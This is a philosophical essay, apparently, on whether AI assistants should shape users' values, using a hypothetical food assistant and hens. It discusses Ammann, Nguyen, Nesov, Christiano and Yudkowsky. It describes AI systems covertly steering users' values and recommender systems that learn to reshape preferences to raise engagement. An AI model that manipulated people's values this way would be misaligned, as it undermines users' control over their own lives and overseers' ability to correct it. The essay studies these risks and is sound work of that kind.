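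A chatbot's effect on variety also seems to depend on its design. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), opinions drew closer after group discussion in every condition, and most among people who had first reflected with an AI's help. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that widened the range of arguments small groups considered by supplying ones they had missed. Flattery might instead reinforce people's existing differences. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people do. This evidence mostly concerns opinions and texts over short periods, whereas Mill was concerned with how people live over decades.

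Defenders of guidance can reply that the variety Mill wanted is already missing. If MacAskill is right about animal farming, nearly everyone is making the same mistake now, and an assistant that questions the practice adds a dissenting voice. If it persuaded only one user in a thousand, Mill would probably have welcomed the result. His argument gets stronger as the influence grows and fewer companies exert it. Because it is an argument against concentrated influence, intended or not, it also applies to careless defaults, such as the one that made an assistant breezy about meat.

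### Values that nobody chose

Economist Robin Hanson doubts that changing values are a problem specific to AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will probably soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. In a 2012 comment, Hanson noted that faster change sets generations against each other, because older people live to see younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

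In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) later turned this argument against those who expect AI to destroy everything of value. By his account, they argue that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will eventually want. He replies that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom selection or culture had changed. When people object that AI will change faster, he answers that culture will change quickly too, and that he doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter.

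Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or there is a lot of random drift, though a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. For example, nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and hierarchies stricter. He thinks technological and economic change largely caused many past changes in values. A commenter objected that India has for centuries had far more vegetarians than China, which suggests that culture can greatly affect animals whatever the technology. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last, but thought technology had mattered more over very long periods.

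If all this is right, it supports the reply to the argument from drift that values have always changed with circumstances. But a long history doesn't make a process harmless, as the spread of slavery shows. Hanson's own forecast of a fiftyfold acceleration also suggests that the coming century will be very unusual. Garfinkel separates whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. He thinks the changes AI brings could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers, partly because AI systems needn't share the biases that biology gives human values.

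The same history weakens the complaint against designers. Consider a user whose feelings about hens come from childhood dinners, the price of meat and a film she saw at nine. She didn't choose or authorise these influences, so she can't complain that the company took away control she once had over her values. The history also gives little support to Lewis's fear of conditioners. If competition and drift keep undoing what each generation intends, today's designers won't settle anything for long either. If AI lets them succeed where earlier generations failed, the past offers no reassurance. Garfinkel allows for this when he says that strong coordination might give humanity a rare chance to lock things in. Opponents of guidance therefore can't easily fear the conditioners while remaining unconcerned about drift.

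They can still point out that no one directs drift. No one could be asked to justify the shift to farming, but users can ask a company why its assistant talks about hens as it does, and object to the answer. People can also lose control of their own lives even if they never controlled the long-run future. Garfinkel illustrates this with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. He suggests that those people may have about as much say over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but much less control over their own lives. A user who can't tell what her assistant is steering her toward caring about has lost a little of that control, even if she was never going to determine her great-grandchildren's values.

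## The case for protecting the process and leaving the outcome open

A user who can't tell what her assistant is steering her toward has grounds for complaint even if her new values turn out to be excellent. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, built a general account on complaints like this in *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 sequence of posts. She argues, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* does, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Her argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

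People's values change as they learn, have new experiences and reflect, and an AI system that chooses what they see or helps them reason can affect all three.

The claim that values are malleable is more contested. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, counts replacing, adding or refining a value as value change. A woman who comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat has replaced a value. A woman who used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones, has refined hers. In each case the person must have been able to reach a different view, or she was only discovering a value she already had. Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they never imagined, such as new forms of contraception or, one day, artificial wombs. They can't already have held a view on all of these,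 so when they form one, their values change.

An opponent could say that only superficial values change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he learns that it's empty, but he likes chocolate as much as before. Likewise, a user who starts to care about hens may only have found a new way to pursue some deeper, fixed aim. Ammann replies that we can always suppose a deeper value that stayed the same, so the supposition fits every change and predicts none. That is a good reply to someone who says that people do everything for pleasure, but it doesn't show that deeper values never explain a change. A user who gives up a brand of eggs as soon as she learns about the cages probably cared about hens all along.

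### Why the process and not the result

Ammann judges a value change by how it came about, because a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which she would judge it. A user who thinks that worrying about hens is absurd might, after coming to care about them, think that she used to be callous. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i* describes the same difficulty for decisions. Whether to take an umbrella depends on how likely rain is and how much a person minds getting wet. But someone deciding whether to have a child may expect to value different things once the child is born, and it isn't obvious whether her present or later values should count. Ammann concludes that asking whether a value change is good in itself is confusing and maybe confused. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions.

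This argument is weaker than it may seem. A user has no neutral position from which to judge a change in her own values, but if there are moral truths, they stay the same when her values change, so they still provide a standard. Sometimes a person's earlier and later values don't even conflict, as when a man wants to lose his temper less often and is glad when he manages it. Still, the designers of an assistant for 300 million people have no agreed standard for which values people should end up with. Agreement about the process may be easier to find. For example, people who disagree about how much a hen matters might well agree that nobody should use drugs to change their opinion on it.

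### Three ways of coming to love jazz

Daniel finds jazz dull, and he slept through parts of a concert he went to with a friend who loves it. He suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first but eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does.

Elsa had no taste for jazz either before she joined a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make all its members love jazz, and Elsa comes to love it too.

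Finley has no opinion about jazz. A video platform's recommender system, the software that picks what each viewer sees, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz and has begun going to concerts and reading books about it.

All of them end up loving jazz, so someone who thinks things went wrong for Elsa but not for Daniel can't be objecting to the result. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology and she had very little say in what happened, so a free choice at the start isn't enough to make a change legitimate. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Ammann's criterion, which she derives from this contrast, is that a value change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it herself and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. *Self-determination* here covers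 the person's part in starting and steering a change as well as her ability to end it.

Ammann thinks Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the platform's commercial interests influenced what it recommended, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back and reflect. Most users of the food assistant would be in Finley's position, since they came for recipes.

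### What Daniel knew beforehand

Daniel can't have gone to the second concert because he valued jazz, since he didn't value it yet. The philosopher Agnes Callard described another kind of reason in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). A person who sets out to appreciate classical music knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. She acts on what Callard calls a *proleptic reason*, which rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Ammann needs something like this, because if Daniel had no reason to pursue jazz before he loved it, his love would be as much of an accident as Finley's, and it would be hard to say in what sense he had determined it himself.

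Callard also thinks that becoming someone with new values takes continuing work. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Aspiration*, she rejects the assumption that a person decides to be different and the change then happens on its own. If she is right, self-determination has to continue throughout the change.

Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, gives a reason to put less weight on the initial choice. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could have learned in no other way and also changes her core preferences or goals. Her main example is becoming a parent. Learning of this kind can also happen without any change of goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a fruit whose taste no description can convey. But when an experience changes a person's values as well, she has to agree to it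 before she knows what she is agreeing to. Being able to stop later, when she knows more, then has to provide some of the protection that informed consent would otherwise give her.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several of their arguments. Someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like, and someone with a good imagination may be able to extrapolate from an evening of babysitting. These objections look strong for a change as modest as coming to care about hens, because a user who wonders what that would be like can ask a vegetarian.

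Slow changes pose a harder problem for Ammann's criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love transforms people gradually. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee or dinner with them doesn't transform anyone, but after some decades a person may be living a life she couldn't have imagined. She could have left at any time, but her reasons for leaving changed with each step, so she may never have wanted to. An assistant that mentioned hens once a month might change a user a great deal in the same way, without ever making it harder for her to object.

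### Pills, bridges and buttons

One reader of Ammann's posts considered some simpler tests. A value change might be illegitimate when something physically interferes with the brain, as heroin or an iron rod through the skull does. But antidepressants also interfere with the brain, and few people would call recovery from depression illegitimate. Perhaps a drug is acceptable if the patient takes it voluntarily, but a patient could do that and, through very bad luck, develop schizophrenia. That suggests that people must approve of the predictable effects in advance. In response to this last test, the reader brought up a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1 per cent more like a mass murderer.

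A man who takes this pill knows what it does, chooses it freely and can refuse the next one. Ammann's criterion gives no obvious reason to call the change illegitimate. But after one pill he minds murder slightly less, which makes the second million slightly more tempting. After a hundred pills he would be very rich and entirely like a mass murderer. He could protect himself by signing a contract that forbids his future self to take any more, but his future self might want another pill, and the contract would then prevent him from redirecting his own development. The reader didn't know whether such a contract would be legitimate.

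It matters which of the man's selves has to be in control. If it's the earlier self, the contract is acceptable, but a boy of fifteen could also bind himself never to become a vegetarian. If it's the later self, nobody can protect their values against gradual corruption. Ammann turned to the process because a person's earlier and later standards may disagree about the result. They can also disagree about the process, but probably less often, since nearly everyone would object to what happened to Elsa, both before and after their values changed.

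Another reader suggested that some value changes might be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might want such a change now, and still approve of it with full information and plenty of time to think, but be unable to interrupt it once it had begun. The reader thought this change would be acceptable even though it would be illegitimate by Ammann's criterion. Ammann saw the appeal of this view, but she doubted that a person has a single set of idealised values, and asked how anyone could apply the test without knowing what someone with those values would approve of. Her reply is a good answer to a company that claims to know what its users would want on reflection, but a weaker one to an alcoholic who asks a clinic to keep her in for a month whatever she says later, because the alcoholic is relying on what she wants now, which she has stated.

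Ammann herself raised the most troubling case, a button that would magically make everyone in the world oppose war. Her criterion forbids pressing it unless it worked through a process that everyone involved could back out of. She conceded that anyone who follows the criterion will sometimes miss changes that would have been good from many points of view, and said that this gives it a flavour of "limited ambition". She accepts this limitation because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse.

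That harm falls mainly on those who die in the wars, not on the people whose values stay as they are. Similarly, a slave in 1750 would have gained nothing from knowing that his owner was free to revise his own values at his own pace. Defenders of the criterion can reply that the slave needed the law to free him, and that a law can do this without changing anyone's mind. This reply is fair but incomplete, and it also applies to Carlsmith's Nazi if he can be stopped without a dart. But someone has to want the law first, and hens will get a law to protect them only if enough people who eat chicken come to care about them. The criterion lets those people take as long as they like.

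A comment on Ammann's *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* proposes a different test. Designers would estimate what a person's values would have been if the AI had done nothing, and judge the AI's actions by those values. An AI that passed couldn't lead people into states of mind they would otherwise have deplored. An AI also couldn't pass the test by talking users into approving of it, because the estimated values don't change as the AI influences the user. The commenter admitted that the test might block some beneficial changes too, because they wouldn't have happened without the AI. The values a user would have had without the AI also come partly from meat advertising and the price of chicken, and it isn't clear why those values should be the standard.

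### How a change can fail to happen

Most discussion of AI and values is about unwanted change, but Ammann also worries that people will lose the chance to make changes they would have made for themselves. She argues that a society which systematically kept its members from exploring new values would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. It would restrict their freedom on two well-known accounts, whether freedom means not being subject to arbitrary power or shaping one's own life. She also draws on the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of designing a society without knowing one's place in it. Someone in that position wouldn't know which values they would start with, so they would want everyone to be free to revise theirs.

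AI could restrict this freedom without forbidding anything. To explain how, Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two people who took their Fitbits on a long holiday in Europe. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps were more important than art or friendship. Their Fitbits gave them a clear number for walking, but they had none for friendship. He calls it *value capture* when a person adopts a simplified value from outside without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their reasoning.

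He finds a larger example in the work of the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants had to compare places with different missions, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings existed, most applicants seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions, because pursuing them lowered their rank and so reduced donations and applications.

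Another effect is *value collapse*, in which very explicit values discourage people from exploring what else might be valuable by making new candidates easy to dismiss. In Ammann's account, what people value affects what they notice. A precise measure of a value, such as a student's average grade, defines more sharply what deserves attention, but it always leaves something out, such as curiosity or wisdom. Normally people would notice the omission and correct the measure, but the measure itself leads them to pay less attention to what it leaves out. It therefore tends to stay as it is while the neglected values fade. Ammann doesn't object to measures as such, since without grades it would be hard to compare a student's work in history and mathematics, and she doesn't claim that they always have this effect.

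Ammann expects AI to make this problem worse. A person who sorts job applications by a fixed list of criteria may come across an odd candidate and realise that the list is wrong. An AI system that applies the same list more efficiently will reject the candidate, and the firm won't discover the mistake. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit its user's existing values will make him less likely to discover new values. Ammann also imagines an assistant that makes its user easier to please by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. The assistant would then be changing the preferences it is supposed to predict. These examples are plausible, but she gives no data on how often such things happen.

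Nguyen's work also raises a problem for Ammann's criterion. People often buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, and they can take it off whenever they like. By the criterion, this looks close to Daniel's case. But Nguyen thinks value capture can be harmful even when it is fully informed and consensual, because the harm comes from living by values that don't fit one's own life. He once tried to explain the harm as a loss of autonomy, but gave up that argument after reading feminist work on how much even autonomous people get their values from others. He is still undecided whether a better version is possible.

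Nguyen's own example of healthy influence is jazz. A friend talked him into it, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still loved exactly what she loved in it. Where a value came from matters less to him than whether its owner later adapts it. Finley might fare better under this view than under Ammann's criterion, because someone who has moved on from the videos to concerts and books has plenty of chances to develop tastes that the platform never suggested.

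White (2024) goes further in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, arguing that value collapse, not loss of control, explains what is harmful about targeted advertising and recommendations. Many critics say that these technologies seize attention in a way people can't resist. White answers that attention also depends on people's past experience, moods and motives, and that most online advertising doesn't work. In one 2009 study, about 8 per cent of users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks on advertisements. These figures are old and concern shopping, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that talks with its users every day. They are still evidence against treating every recommender as a mild version of Elsa's cult. Ammann's criterion can accommodate White's objection because it allows for degrees of control, but it needs Nguyen's point about adaptation to explain what is wrong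 when people willingly hand over their values.

### What this means for the food assistant

The criterion clearly rules out an assistant that exploits a user's low mood, even if he has asked for help in caring more about animals. It also rules out a secret policy of increasing concern for hens, because a user who doesn't know about the policy can't decide to stop or redirect its influence on her. The other half of Ammann's demand rules out deflecting every question about slaughterhouses. It also counts against an assistant that notices a user eats chicken three nights a week and from then on suggests only meals with chicken.

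Leaving the outcome open means applying the same standard whichever way a user wants to change. Suppose a man has taken a job on a poultry farm and asks the assistant to help him become less squeamish about slaughter. He has a reason to change and can stop whenever he likes. An assistant that judges only the process should therefore help him without a lecture, just as it would help a user who wants to care more about animals.

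Other designs are harder to assess. An assistant might add one accurate line about farming to a recipe, explain why, and let users turn the line off. The user didn't start this, but she can easily end it, so her position is roughly the same as Finley's. The assistant could instead discuss farming only when she asks. That leaves the first step to her, but Daniel took his first step only after a friend had given him some idea that jazz might be worth the trouble. A user who never comes across the question of how hens live may never have a proleptic reason to look into it. It is unclear whether an assistant that says nothing has prevented a legitimate change or merely failed to prompt one, and Ammann's account doesn't cover how much prompting designers owe people.

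Or suppose the assistant gives every product an animal welfare score out of 100. A shopper who turns the score on and sometimes asks herself whether it still reflects what she cares about is using it as a tool. Another shopper with the same feature may buy whatever scores above 90 and stop thinking about the animals, including any that the score leaves out. The company could reduce this danger by leaving the score off by default and letting users change what goes into it, although most people probably wouldn't change either setting.

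The criterion also applies to one person at a time, so it leaves open whether a company had the authority to influence 300,000 people. A user who takes no interest in how her values develop has the ability that Ammann wants to protect, but in practice it may be only a setting on a page she has never opened, and she is unlikely to slow, stop or redirect any change in them.

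## The case for holding the controllers' own values fixed

Suppose the people who build the food assistant also cook with it. Over five years, its breezy tone makes them less troubled by slaughter, as it does their users. When they review the assistant for value drift, they find nothing to correct, because they judge it by values that have shifted in the same way as their users'. Ammann's criterion protects their freedom to stop at any point, but they never saw a reason to stop.

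Nesov's reply at the end of the 2018 exchange concerns this kind of failure. Spelled out, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. To tell whether a change in values is good, someone has to judge it by a standard.
2. If the change has altered the standard too, a favourable verdict proves little, since people can come to approve of almost anything.
3. An unaltered standard can correct a bad change only if it remains in control.
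4. So an AI and its controllers, taken together, should show no value drift, although value change may be good in the people who live in the world they manage.

The man with the million-dollar pills shows why the second step matters, because he judges each pill by the values the last one left him with. If he had judged the hundredth pill by his original values, he would have refused it.

Nesov called his requirement *agent tiling*. The Alignment Forum's entry on *tiling agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then build further versions. The original agent needs a way to trust that they will all keep roughly its goals. If every version reasons from the same axioms, trusting a successor would mean proving that whatever it concludes is true. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic prevents this, because a consistent system can't prove in general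 that everything it proves is true. People have no axioms to compare, so the analogy offers no method for keeping human controllers' values stable, but it shows how strict the requirement is. Nesov would let parts of the system change their values, and let the whole sacrifice less important aims to more important ones, but only where that would be best according to the original values.

If there are moral truths, they would rebut the first two steps of the argument but not the third, because controllers whose values had drifted might no longer recognise those truths or care about them.

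### Idealised values and current opinions

Nesov used "values" to mean idealised values, so controllers can hold them fixed and still change their opinions as often as they like. Suppose a designer starts to care about hens after visiting a farm. If she would have cared about them all along with full information and time to think, her idealised values have stayed the same and she has learned more about them.

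The argument is much weaker if the values held fixed are the controllers' current opinions. An AI that kept to its controllers' opinions about hens this year would go on treating hens the same way even after all the controllers had changed their minds for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a smaller version of this problem. An assistant that closely fits a user's past preferences earns his trust, so he relies on it more, and its growing influence then holds him to the preferences it first learned. The paper calls this the *trust trap*.

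Idealised values avoid the trap, but nobody can look them up. The controllers could follow them only by relying on somebody's estimate of them, or on a procedure for making such estimates. In practice, the controllers would be holding a procedure fixed, so the position is only as good as that procedure.

The controllers and the people AI serves can be the same people. Designers use their own products, and if a company builds its assistant to serve each user faithfully, the users are controllers too. Nesov concluded that the same people can't easily fill both roles, because a change in values that may be good for them as people served by AI is a mistake in them as controllers. Giving the roles to different people would solve this, but it would put a small group with fixed values in charge of a population whose values change, which is close to what Lewis feared. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's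 proposals might avoid this problem in other ways. Christiano would keep people away from the pressures most likely to distort their values, and Yudkowsky would use a standard that no living person holds.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

In 2018, Christiano suggested that people reflect in seclusion, which in its extreme form meant keeping a person in a box, or perhaps in cold storage, until they had matured. He developed the idea in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). Deliberation in his sense includes working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people towards whatever wins, including the ideologies that spread best.

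Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they know what they want. They would have to halt any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage, which is a lot to ask. Or they could have aligned AI systems earn money, fight and keep them safe while they deliberate. Once the AIs are good enough, Alice and Bob can contribute so little that they lose nothing by staying out of the contest. When they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained for them. Without AI, years of competing would have changed them both before they got round to deliberating. If the AIs were misaligned, the future would be shaped by whatever goals the most capable systems happened to have.

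Christiano pictured communities that go on living recognisable lives, change slowly, and raise new generations who refine their norms by talking. He didn't expect most people to live in boxes.

Christiano's proposal falls short of what Nesov asked for. The people deliberating are meant to change, and nobody compares their final values with their original ones. If each person has a single set of idealised values, undisturbed thought may be a good way to find it, and Christiano and Nesov want much the same thing. Otherwise, Christiano protects a process, as Ammann does, and fixes only who will eventually own the resources.

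Persuasion also makes the separation incomplete. Alice and Bob learn from talking to each other, but each could mislead the other, and fear of being misled gives both a reason to become smarter faster than they would like. They could deliberate apart for a very long time, but either might turn hostile before they met again. Christiano doubted that the problem has a clean solution.

### Extrapolating what people would want

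In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, described a standard that an AI would work out for itself by studying people. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his *volition*. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition much further, to what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. It would act where these extrapolated volitions agree.

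Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might grow into any of several people. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. When the AI measured agreement, a strong and clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. If the extrapolation grew too chaotic, he wanted the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

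This largely removes the difficulty about roles. A designer who had become unconcerned about eating meat would count for no more than anyone else, and the AI would consider what she would think on reflection rather than her present opinion. But it would still extrapolate from people's existing values, so an assistant that had already changed most people's values would have changed what the AI starts from. The AI would also not extrapolate from hens, so they would count only as far as idealised humans cared about them.

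Yudkowsky intended this procedure as an *initial dynamic*, which could rewrite or replace itself if extrapolated humanity preferred something else. He thought it had to be collective for that reason, since a collective procedure could replace itself with a separate one for each person, while separate procedures would have no way to redesign the rules between them. The programmers fix only where the process starts, and he admitted that this alone might make an enormous difference.

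The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: the procedure would be extremely difficult to implement, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky called his essay on it obsolete within two days, because he had confused a way to find out what people want with a description of a nice place to live. The proposal is best read as a specification of what a fixed standard would have to do, since nobody knows how to build one.

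### Fixing the wrong standard

A standard that nobody can change keeps its mistakes. In the comments on his 2021 essay, Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 20 per cent of the future's potential value. Half of that loss would come from failures that the wisest people alive could have avoided, and he thought these would mostly involve people locking in a poor view. Dai thought the total loss was easily more than 50 per cent. Both figures are guesses, as were the ones they gave in 2018.

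People could lock in their own values without a dictator forcing them to. Dai worried about people who fall for a bad idea and then ask their AIs to make sure they never give it up. An AI could hold them to that long after they would have changed their minds on their own. Christiano thought totalitarian states accounted for only a small part of the danger, and was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. If "values" means current opinions, such restrictions are nearly the opposite of what Nesov advised.

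Someone has to choose the procedure for finding idealised values, even if, as a defender can say, those values are by definition free of such mistakes. Carlsmith examines the options in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). If people's actual attitudes determine the procedure, those attitudes do not receive the scrutiny that all their other attitudes do, and some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs while they were still ignorant. If their idealised attitudes determine it, the definition is circular. The approval of whoever went through a procedure is not enough either, since a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

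Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should replace the arrangement or shut down if people's extrapolated selves would object to it. This works only if the extrapolation is sound enough to predict the objection, so he also considered a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He was uneasy about this too. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A judge with present-day opinions might prevent a disaster, but might also block a moral advance comparable to abolition.

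Leaving everything open to revision isn't safe either. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a group can become permanently confident of something false when its members keep hearing their own beliefs back from one another and count them as fresh evidence. This happens if the feedback amplifies itself, which mathematically means that the matrix of how much each member trusts each other member has a spectral radius (its largest absolute eigenvalue) above 1. A group of about a hundred people and one AI meets this condition if the people and the AI discount each other's reported beliefs by a factor of less than ten. The theorem is about beliefs, and the paper leaves open how far other forces would counteract the loop. Still, a company that retrained its assistant each year on what its users then thought about hens could end up with a fixed view that nobody chose. This supports Nesov's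 wish for a reference outside the loop, if the loop hasn't already shaped that reference.

### What isolation does to people

Christiano's plan secludes people to protect them from competition, but seclusion would also change them. Yudkowsky insisted that an AI shouldn't extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", because people help make one another decent. Christiano agreed that contact with others helps people stay sane and become who they want to be. His plan therefore works better for communities than for isolated individuals, although a community can also go wrong.

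Competition may also limit the influence of groups that reason badly. Christiano described a community whose habits of reasoning are so bad that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. Normally it would lose out to groups with more accurate views, but under a perfect separation it would keep its full share for ever. He found this frightening, though on balance he still favoured separation.

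Dai went further, suggesting that deliberation may have come as far as it has only because of competition. Today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment, and they spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their neighbours' living standards. Without that pressure, those standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence, but pointed to what he saw as severe decline around him, including friends he couldn't talk out of conspiracy theories.

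Their disagreement is partly about degree. Christiano thought competitive discipline might halve the 10 per cent loss from avoidable failures, which makes perfect isolation about 5 percentage points worse than a world that kept such discipline without other drawbacks. If Dai is right that hardly anyone can reason well without outside pressure, the loss from isolation could be far larger. Either way, seclusion itself influences a person's values, so someone who chooses it for the controllers is choosing one influence over others.

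There may not be time for deliberation anyway. Christiano imagined it taking ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted when questioned that this might not be realistic.

### More than one idealised self

Nesov's argument depends heavily on the assumption that each person has a single set of idealised values, which Ammann doubted. If a person had several incompatible sets, controllers couldn't use them as a standard to judge whether their own values had drifted.

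Carlsmith asks his readers to imagine a novel that reliably turns people into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealisation includes reading the novel, he has egoistic values, and afterwards he will think it opened his eyes. Otherwise he has altruistic values, and the novel is a kind of brainwashing. More information won't settle which idealisation is right, because he already knows what the novel would do to him.

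If several endpoints were each best by their own standards, Yudkowsky would accept any of them that was a nice place to live. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good future, but it means giving up the claim that there was a single original standard to be faithful to. Nesov seems to have seen this problem, since he asked controllers to preserve their original values only "to the extent that they are defined at all".

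A weaker version of the position would hold fixed only the values that the controllers' possible idealised selves share. Carlsmith thinks a person's idealised selves will probably agree on a good deal even if they never converge. Few of them, for instance, would want to fill the universe with helium. Yudkowsky similarly wanted to require less agreement for a veto than for a command. Controllers would then have a firm reason to reject an assistant that made everyone indifferent to cruelty. But their idealised selves may well disagree about how much a hen's suffering should count against a cheap dinner, and Carlsmith thinks that at such points people have to decide for themselves what to become. A controller who does so acquires a value that the original standard didn't contain, so she can't use that standard to judge whether she chose well.

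## Whether designers can avoid influencing values

An assistant that gives out recipes has to describe food somehow, and the description may affect what its users care about. Anyone who thinks designers should not steer users' values assumes that designers can avoid such effects. Suppose three companies ship the same cheerful line about roast chicken, and it makes users slightly less troubled by slaughter. The first company's designers *aimed* at this effect when they chose the line. The second company's designers *foresaw* the effect because it showed up in tests, but kept the line because users liked it. The third company's designers never checked for the effect, so they merely *caused* it.

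Designers can always avoid trying to influence users' values, but any assistant that people use will have some influence anyway. Even without the cheerful line, for example, a chicken recipe presents chicken as an ordinary thing to eat. Designers can avoid foreseeing such influence by not testing for it, but that leaves users no better off.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that talking with a chatbot influenced people's values, though nobody intended it to. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The others read a fixed text of considerations drawn from the same three models. On a standard values questionnaire, the chatbot users later gave more weight to personal concerns,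 relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from values to do with personal advancement.

The difference had almost vanished by the next task, which participants did without AI, so this wasn't a lasting change in values. The comparison group had also read AI-generated text, so the experiment measured only the added effect of conversation. But it shows that telling a chatbot not to take sides doesn't stop it from affecting what people give weight to.

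### How systems change what they predict

Recommender systems can change people even when designers give them no instructions about values. Designers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. Clicks depend on what the user wants at that moment, so a system can earn more over time by showing videos that turn the user into someone who clicks more. Training can produce this strategy even if nobody at the company has thought of it. Finley's obsession with jazz could have started this way.

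The abstract of *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* describes this as a loop in which designers use engagement as a stand-in for what people value, the system changes those values, and people's changed behaviour becomes the new target. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) makes a similar point about AI models in general. Researchers use models trained on a culture to represent it, but companies build chatbots from the same kind of model, and those chatbots then influence the culture. A forecast that a user will want more videos can come true because the system acted on the forecast.

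There is some experimental evidence that platforms affect their users. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less and became less politically polarised. However, the study didn't isolate the effect of Facebook's recommender from that of the platform as a whole, or measure values in the sense used here.

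### A model of changing preferences

Suppose a user normally spends her evenings studying, which she rates 6, rather than watching videos, which she rates 4. Her assistant starts pushing videos, and soon she watches them instead, rating videos 9 and studying 2. The push has lowered the value of her evenings from 6 to 4 if we use her original ratings. It has raised their value from 6 to 9 if we judge each outcome by the ratings she would have in it, because without the push she would still be studying and rating it 6. Both calculations are correct, so whether the assistant has served her well depends on which ratings count.

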